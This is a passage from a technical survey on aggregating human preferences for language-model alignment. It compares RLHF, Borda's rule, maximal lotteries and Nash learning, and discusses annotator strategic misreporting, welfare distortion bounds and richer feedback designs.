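With at least five responses and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences, exactly one rule qualifies. It ranks lottery p above lottery q when a random annotator is more likely to prefer a draw from p to a draw from q than the reverse. The maximal lotteries are those it ranks at least as high as every other lottery.

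Maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem by giving up a collective ranking. The rule compares single responses by majority vote, so its preferences can form cycles. Continuity and convexity guarantee a best lottery even when no single response is best.

The theorem also assumes that annotators' preferences over lotteries follow from their rankings in the same way as the collective's, so that each annotator prefers the lottery that more often gives the better response. Someone who ranks an excellent answer first, an adequate one second and a dangerous one last must then prefer a model that is excellent 51% of the time and dangerous 49% of the time to one that is always adequate. Few people would accept the first model as a medical chatbot. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments that support such preferences, and acknowledge that the assumption rules out differences in how strongly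 annotators prefer one response to another. If annotators instead maximise expected utility, an anonymous rule can meet Arrow's conditions only when each annotator sorts the responses into at most two classes, and with four or more responses the result is approval voting.

This version of IIA concerns comparisons between lotteries, and it does not keep a response's probability stable. If we remove C from the profile of 23 annotators, A's probability rises from 27% to 100% because A beats B, and B's falls from 64% to zero. So the lottery violates removal stability and Luce's condition. The lottery does not change when the removed response had zero probability. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates choosing among four budgets, where the solution gives budgets A and B a sixth each and C two thirds. Withdrawing D, which has no share, leaves the other shares unchanged, even though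 D beats B in a majority vote.

### Narrow majorities and near-copies

If 51% of annotators prefer one response to each of its rivals, a maximal lottery gives that response probability one, even if the other 49% all share the same favourite. Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because it gives several answers when there is no Condorcet winner. But it gives several answers only when majorities conflict or tie, and the probabilities don't measure the size of any group. On a moral question with two possible answers, a maximal lottery always gives the majority's answer unless the population is exactly tied.

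The same sharp threshold explains the sensitivity to approximate clones that Halpern and colleagues point out. Suppose B beats R by 50.05% to 49.95% and gets probability one. A developer then adds R′, a slightly better paraphrase of R, which beats R and beats B by 50.05% to 49.95%. B's probability falls to zero, although support for R and R′ against B differs by only a tenth of a percentage point. With smaller margins, the same thing would happen with an even closer paraphrase. If the original lottery is unique, a close enough copy hardly changes the other responses' probabilities, but no fixed degree of closeness is enough for every profile. A KL penalty smooths these jumps, as shown earlier.

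### Learning the lottery without a reward

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ z). Training then plays the preference game from the discussion of KL penalties, in which a policy π facing an opponent π′ has the payoff

Σ π(y)π′(z)P(y ≻ z).

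Because P(y ≻ z) = 1/2 + M(y, z)/2, this payoff is one half plus half the expected margin. Adding a constant and rescaling don't change the best strategies, so without a KL penalty the solution is the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero et al.) proves this and shows that it still holds if indifferent annotators choose at random. Developers should therefore shuffle the order of the two responses, since an indifferent annotator may tend to pick the first.

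One practical method, self-play preference optimisation, samples several responses from the current policy and scores each by its average share against the others. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats. Each score is a Borda score measured against the current policy, so in the running example B overtakes R once G becomes rare. If the preferences form a cycle, the policy may keep shifting towards whichever response beats its current most likely one, so the method returns an average of the policies from all rounds.

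A preference model can represent cycles that a reward cannot. In the cycle of two-thirds majorities from Dong and colleagues, a reward that matched the majorities exactly would need a gap of log 2 at every step, which is impossible because reward gaps around a loop always add up to zero.

Giving up the reward has disadvantages. A reward model scores 100 responses in 100 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. A developer can also use a reward to filter training data or pick the best of several samples, whereas the share of annotators who prefer a response to one alternative doesn't show how good it is overall. The lottery gives little information about the responses it rejects. In the running example, R and G both get probability zero, though everyone prefers R to G. The preference model also has to estimate many more numbers accurately. Ma and colleagues warn that errors in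 estimated margins carry over into the equilibrium, especially when feedback covers only a few of the possible comparisons.

Users may also object to randomness. Someone who asks the same question twice can get conflicting answers, and a majority would prefer some other answer to each of them. Language models already vary their answers because of sampling, but in a maximal lottery a dispute over values is decided by chance.

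### Three colours and a small language model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They asked the model for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and a simulated annotator, who picked the colour they ranked higher. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model in the standard way, and another with self-play preference optimisation.

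| Simulated annotators | Standard training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rank R, G, B and 3 rank B, R, G | almost always R | almost always B |
| The same annotators without G | almost always B | almost always B |
| A symmetric cycle of three | always one colour (G in this run) | each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows reproduce the running example. Adding green makes the standard method switch from the majority's choice to the Borda winner, while self-play stays with blue. In the cycle, all three colours have equal Borda scores in theory, but chance differences in the data or training gave one colour a slightly higher reward, and optimisation magnified that difference.

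A toy test like this can show that gradient training on a finite sample reaches the outcomes the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence about the methods themselves, because the self-play model looked up each pair's share in the dataset instead of learning a preference model, whereas the standard method had to fit a neural reward model. The researchers also filled a tenth of each self-play batch with colours drawn uniformly, so that the policy kept seeing all three, and neither shortcut is available for free text. The added-option case tests only the removal of a losing response, which does not change a maximal lottery, and not the removal of a response from a cycle.

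With free text, there may be no Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that the Smith set still exists. This is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it, and a maximal lottery chooses only from this group. On a request to summarise the French Revolution, for instance, the Smith set might contain many good summaries and exclude the bad ones. This guarantee is useful if the set is small, but a few upsets can make the set very large. In the example with four budgets, it contains all four.

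### Making probability follow group size

Kim and colleagues, in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want a policy that reflects how many people favour each response. Let w(y) be the share of annotators who rank y first. Picking one annotator at random and giving their favourite answer would match these shares exactly, but pooled comparisons do not reveal first choices. They therefore propose two axioms that a rule based on pairwise shares can meet:

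- Population-proportional alignment: π(y) ≥ α·w(y) for every response y, where α is positive and may depend on the profile.
- Population-bounded manipulability: if the annotators who rank y first misreport their rankings, y gets a probability of at most γ₁w(y) + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

Borda's rule and maximal lotteries fail both axioms, since each can give zero probability to a response that almost half the annotators rank first. No rule can satisfy the first axiom and Condorcet consistency together, because Condorcet consistency requires giving a Condorcet winner probability one, while the first axiom requires giving other annotators' favourites a positive probability.

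Their method starts from each response's worst pairwise result:

u(y) = the smallest value of P(y ≻ z) over all rivals z.

Everyone who ranks y first also prefers it to each rival, so w(y) can't exceed u(y). The policy gives each response a probability proportional to u(y), π(y) = u(y)/Σu, so π(y) is at least w(y)/Σu. The first axiom therefore holds with α = 1/Σu, which a developer can calculate from the comparisons.

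In the running example, u is 0.4 for R, 0.6 for B and 0 for G, which are exactly the shares of first choices. In the profile of 23 annotators, u matches the first-choice shares only approximately.

| Response | First choices | Maximal lottery | Proportional to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 27% | 28% |
| B | 39% | 64% | 38% |
| C | 26% | 9% | 34% |

Kim and colleagues prove that the rule is monotonic and Pareto efficient, and that a group that misreports can't raise its favourite above (w(y) + 1)/2. This limit is loose, since it lets a group of 20% raise its favourite to 60%. They also prove that with m responses, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/m on every profile.

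Long lists of responses cause a more practical problem. Suppose two good answers are tied, and each of 98 poor answers loses to both by 95% to 5% and does at least that well against the other poor answers. Then u is 0.5 for each good answer and 0.05 for each poor one, so the poor answers together get 83% of the probability. The rule is also vulnerable to clones. Adding an exact copy of B to the running example gives each version a u of 0.5 and raises B's total probability from 60% to 71%.

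The developer can move the policy towards majority rule by raising a parameter β, with π(y) proportional to u(y)exp(βu(y)). As β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the largest u, which is the minimax winner and therefore the Condorcet winner when one exists. In the running example, setting β = 10 raises the probability of B from 60% to 92%.

Kim and colleagues first tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often an annotator would prefer a film drawn from the policy to one drawn uniformly, and the largest α the policy achieved. Standard reward learning won 77.8% of these comparisons and Nash learning 77.1%, both with an α of zero. The proportional policy won 59.9% with an α of 0.49. Raising β increased its win rate to 77.8% but reduced its α to zero.

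They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and compared it with DPO. On questions about ten colours with simulated annotators, the version with β = 0 was preferred to the original model 61.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for DPO. Its α was 0.09, so at least one colour got only 9% of its proportional share, while DPO's α was zero. On general instructions, GPT-4.1 acted as the annotator and classified the answers. When the simulated groups wanted different levels of expertise, α was 0.14 for the new method and 0.13 for DPO. When they preferred different styles, α was 0.50 for the new method and 0.38 for DPO, with win rates of 84.0% and 84.8% respectively.

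## Misreporting by annotators and lost welfare

The axioms so far concern how a rule's output relates to the preferences annotators report. They don't cover whether annotators have a reason to report honestly, or how much the chosen responses benefit them.

### A false ranking that pays

In the running example, two annotators rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G. Borda's rule chooses R, although the three prefer B. They can make B win by reporting B, G, R instead.

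| Reports | R | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| The three report B, G, R | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| The other two also report G, R, B | 2 | 6 | 7 |

In pairwise labels, each of the three annotators has to lie only once, by marking G over R. If only two of them lie, B still wins, and if only one does, B ties with R. If the other two annotators retaliate, G wins (last row), although all five prefer R to G.

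A rule is strategy-proof if no annotator can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts every profile, always picks a single winner, and allows at least three responses to win. In a dictatorship, the same annotator's first choice always wins.

Replacing Borda's rule with ranked pairs or Schulze therefore removes the incentive to misreport on some profiles but not all. In the running example, the incentive disappears because both rules choose B, and the two annotators who dislike B can't overturn the majorities formed by the other three.

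The theorem does not cover randomised rules, but maximal lotteries are not strategy-proof either. In the profile of 23 annotators with a majority cycle, two annotators rank C, B, A. If one of them reports C, A, B instead, the probability of C, their favourite, rises from 9% to 23%, and that of A, their last choice, falls from 27% to 23%. Gibbard showed in 1978 that any strategy-proof randomised rule is equivalent to choosing at random among rules that each either depend on only one annotator's ranking or only ever choose between two fixed responses. One such randomised rule picks an annotator at random and gives their favourite response, but pooled labels do not show which response each annotator likes best.

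Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport in RLHF. They cite Michael Dummett's work to show that voters can gain by misreporting under Borda's rule, and don't prove a new theorem themselves. The warning is sound wherever reward learning follows that rule, as the example confirms.

### What strategy-proofness costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use a record of who gave each label. Each of k annotators labels n pairs, and each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. An annotator can cheat by answering as if they had different weights.

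One existing method estimates each annotator's weights separately and picks the policy with the highest cautious estimate of average utility. Suppose the first annotator cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Response a has features (0.5, 0.5) and response b has (0.75, 0). With honest labels the method picks a, which gives each annotator 0.5. If the first annotator labels as if their weights were (1, −1), the summed weights become (1, 0) and the method picks b. The first annotator now gets 0.75 and the second gets 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about.

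Requiring strict strategy-proofness can lose just as much welfare. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility on some problems. Under a dictatorship, for example, the dictator may slightly prefer a response that gives everybody else nothing to one that everybody else loves. Choosing the dictator's favourite gives an average utility of 1/k, while the other response would have given almost 1.

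Their own method is only approximately strategy-proof. It estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. The most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well that person's pairs cover the possible policies.

This guarantee assumes that policies can vary every feature independently. In that case, an annotator in effect votes on whether each feature should go up or down, and with only two options, the annotator gains nothing by lying. But real responses often trade one feature against another, such as helpfulness against harmlessness. The method also needs a lot of data from each person. With 768 features, √(d/n) falls to 0.1 only when each annotator labels 76,800 pairs. The method's average utility approaches the best possible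 only if the median weights approach the average weights, which may not happen if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

Other researchers have proposed paying annotators in ways that make honesty the best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

### Few labels and little knowledge

An annotator who labels one pair and has no idea how other people compare the two responses has no reason to lie. Suppose the annotator prefers y to z, and their beliefs about everyone else's labels would stay the same if y and z were swapped. Under any neutral and monotonic rule, a false label then exchanges the two responses' chances of winning and leaves every other response's chance the same. An honest label gives y the larger of the two chances, so honesty is at least as good as lying.

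But annotators read the responses, and can often guess which are popular. One of the three who prefer B might be asked to compare R and G, recognise R as B's main rival, and mark G as better to help B. But the expected benefit is tiny if thousands of other people are also labelling. Dai and Fleisig's view that strategic voting is less pressing in RLHF is reasonable for a paid annotator working alone through random pairs.

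It is less reasonable for an organised group, or for a few annotators who supply much of the data. A reward model pools labels across prompts, so a group can promote a political slant or a writing style without ever labelling the same pair twice. Its members don't need to state false preferences. Someone who slightly prefers y, and would honestly choose it 60% of the time, can choose it every time and appear to have a strong preference, without any single label looking wrong. As noted earlier, whoever supplies the responses can also manipulate the result by adding clones, but a KL penalty on a preference game limits what one annotator can gain.

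### Equal shares, different welfare

Now suppose every annotator is honest and has a utility for each response, a number that measures how good the response is for them. A developer might want the response with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show with a small example that comparisons cannot always identify it. The example has two populations, each made up of two equal halves.

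| | Utility of y | Utility of z, first half | Utility of z, second half | Average utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Population 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both populations, half the annotators prefer z to y. Any method that uses only the labels must rank y and z the same way in both populations, so its ranking is wrong in at least one of them, however many labels it has.

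If annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in value, their error rates contain some information about how strongly they feel. When the labels are anonymous, this information is still not enough to recover the average utility gap between the responses. Procaccia and colleagues proved this for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to continuous preference models. Halpern and colleagues note that the share of labels for y would reveal the average gap exactly if the probability of choosing y were a linear function of the utility gap. But the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model is nearly straight only for small gaps and flattens for large ones, so a strong preference counts for less than it should.

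Noise can therefore bring Borda's rule closer to average utility. In the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues with two types of user, y₁ has an average reward of 4.5 and y₂ has 5. With equal sampling, y₁ has the higher Borda score, 0.524 against 0.508. If noise halves the effect of every reward gap on the labels, y₂ has the higher score, 0.523 against 0.513.

### When Borda agrees with average utility

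Write each annotator's utility for a response as the population average plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda's rule ranks responses by average utility if

- the deviations for different responses are independent and follow the same distribution, and
- the difference between two deviations has a median of zero and some probability close to zero on either side.

Under these conditions, a response with a higher average beats one with a lower average more than half the time, and does at least as well as the lower one against every other response. Normally distributed deviations of equal size satisfy these conditions.

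The conditions fail if some responses are more divisive than others, or if a person who likes one response tends to like similar ones. Both are common when people disagree because of their values. In the college-admissions example, information about the Pell Grant is the more divisive response.

Borda's rule can also rank alternatives differently from average utility even when every majority agrees with average utility. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the same 60% who value a at 10 all value b at 3.

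| Response | Utilities | Average | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The majorities and average utility both rank the responses a, b, c, but Borda's rule puts b first. A Condorcet-consistent rule would do better here, though it can also do worse, as in the running example when the three who prefer B value R at 0.9.

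In an example from Shirali and colleagues, the Borda count and maximal lotteries both choose the option with the lowest average value. One type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type swaps the values for long and short, and a third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. With equal numbers of each type, the long and short summaries average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1. Shirali and colleagues blame the Borda count for promoting the medium summary. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary also wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so a maximal lottery would always choose it.

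Shirali and colleagues argue that average utility is the right goal because comparisons reveal a person's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards doesn't change their labels or the order of the averages, but it can change which response is best for the worst-off person. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice. But the people with the most extreme preferences can dominate an average, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. Borda's rule gives such preferences less influence because it counts percentiles.

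### How much welfare a rule can lose

If no rule can always find the best response, the next question is how far short each one falls. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that an annotator i prefers y to z with probability

σ(η(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z))).

The number η measures how sharply labels track utility (the paper writes β). A rule's distortion is the largest possible value, over all populations, of

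(highest average utility of any response) / (average utility the rule delivers),

with unlimited labels. A distortion of 2 means that the rule always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

The bounds come from enclosing the logistic curve between straight lines. For utility gaps between 0 and 1, σ(η × gap) − 1/2 is at most η/4 times the gap, the slope of the curve at zero, and at least σ(η) − 1/2 times the gap. Write U(y) for the average utility of y. Averaging over annotators gives

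P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4)U(y) − (σ(η) − 1/2)U(z).

A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against any response, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least zero, with a draw from the lottery as y and the best response as z. The best average therefore exceeds the lottery's by a factor of at most

h(η) = (η/4)/(σ(η) − 1/2) = (η/2)(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)).

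For Borda's rule, the proof has to use the inequality twice, once to compare the winner with a typical sampled response and once to compare the sampled responses with the best one. This gives a limit of h(η)².

| η | Chance of marking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Maximal lottery | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
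| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large η, the distortion of maximal lotteries is about η/2, and that of Borda's rule is between about η and order η². Where Borda's distortion falls in that range is unknown, but it is always higher than h(η) when there are at least three responses.

No rule can guarantee a loss factor below h(η) when each annotator labels one pair. For example, let η = 4.6 and suppose that 18.7% of annotators value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The labels then split evenly on every pair, because many weak preferences offset a few strong ones. The special response has an average utility of 0.187 and the others have 0.081, but nothing in the data shows which one is special. With a long list of responses, any rule will probably pick one of the others, which lowers average utility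 by a factor of about 2.3. Reducing the 0.1 and adjusting the group sizes raises the factor to 2.34.

The bound gets worse as annotators become more accurate, because their mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they prefer one response to another. If they make no mistakes, Borda's distortion is infinite, and even the best randomised rule has distortion that grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of responses. However, noisier labels mean the developer needs more of them for the same precision.

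These are worst cases. They are a reason to choose maximal lotteries as a precaution, but they don't show that a maximal lottery gives more utility than Borda's rule on a typical prompt. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no rule could have a distortion above 2.

### Distortion under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, a fair benchmark is the best policy that stays at least as close to the base policy as the trained policy does. Nash learning keeps its bound of h(η) against this benchmark for any base policy and any strength of penalty. The proof is the same, because the equilibrium policy still wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy within that distance.

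RLHF has no such protection. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. The following example adapts the paper's construction, with η = 4.6.

| Response | Value to 95% of annotators | Value to the other 5% | Average | Share of comparison samples | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.5% | 50% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5% | 50% |
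| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 97% | 0% |

X beats Y in 68% of comparisons, but almost all the data compare X or Y with Z. Y beats Z 5.9% of the time, because a few annotators like Y very much, while X beats Z 4.8% of the time. Y therefore gets a higher Borda score and a higher reward than X. The trained policy can't produce Z, so with a weak KL penalty it almost always produces Y, and average utility is 0.05. Nash learning would choose X, with an average utility of 0.19, almost four times as much.

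The example depends on the earlier mismatch between the comparison distribution and the base policy, so a developer who samples comparisons from the base policy avoids this failure. It also matters that the two responses in a pair are sampled independently, because if they are correlated, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any fixed η, while the bound for Nash learning still holds.

### What richer questions reveal

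Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which aims to estimate disagreement from ordinary pooled labels by fitting a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the first percentile of its fitted distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

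Distributional preference learning is useful as a warning signal, but it can't reliably measure how much people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class, which covers most practical learning methods, can consistently estimate the variance of reward gaps across annotators from anonymous labels. Distributional preference learning produces an estimate only because it assumes that the scores of two responses vary independently.

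Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps. If m is the average reward gap between y and z, and V is its variance across annotators, then

P(y ≻ z) ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO in effect ignores the last term. Shirali and colleagues estimate V from pairs of labels by the same person and add the term to the loss.

However, repeating one question is not always enough. If each annotator compares the special response from the lower-bound example with one of the others twice, with independent slips, 30.5% choose the special response both times and 30.5% choose the other both times. A difference appears only with a third answer, when 22.9% choose the special response every time and 18.7% choose the other every time, because supporters of the special response rarely slip. People also remember their earlier answers, so their slips may not be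 independent. And an annotator who exaggerates by always giving the same answer would look exactly like one with a strong preference.

Asking annotators about three or more responses at once can reveal more than asking about pairs. If half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair is tied, as it would be if all six rankings were equally common. But when asked for the best of the three, nobody in the split population picks B, while a third of the population with all six rankings does. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that a limited number of binary comparisons per person cannot identify annotators' underlying preferences, even with infinitely many people, but that rankings of three or more responses can. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for best-of-three questions,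 and add that the time a person takes to answer can indicate how strongly they feel.

Two comparisons per person can be enough under stronger assumptions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes each person by a vector of weights on known features. According to Halpern and colleagues, the paper shows that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of these vectors under mild conditions, whereas one does not. A developer could then pursue goals other than maximising average welfare. For example, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but a developer who wants to avoid divisive answers would choose the first.

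All these results depend on a model that links choices to strength of preference. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that every person's weight vector has length 1, which fixes how much each person's preferences count. Without an assumption like this, annotators who never make mistakes would give the same answers in Siththaranjan and colleagues' two populations, no matter how often a developer asked.

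A developer may also know which groups a user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses one comparison per person to train a policy that can answer differently depending on the user's groups. The method achieves the bound h(η) within every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with simulated comparisons, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The developer must know users' groups both in training and in use, and the method doesn't help when a prompt calls for the same answer to everyone.
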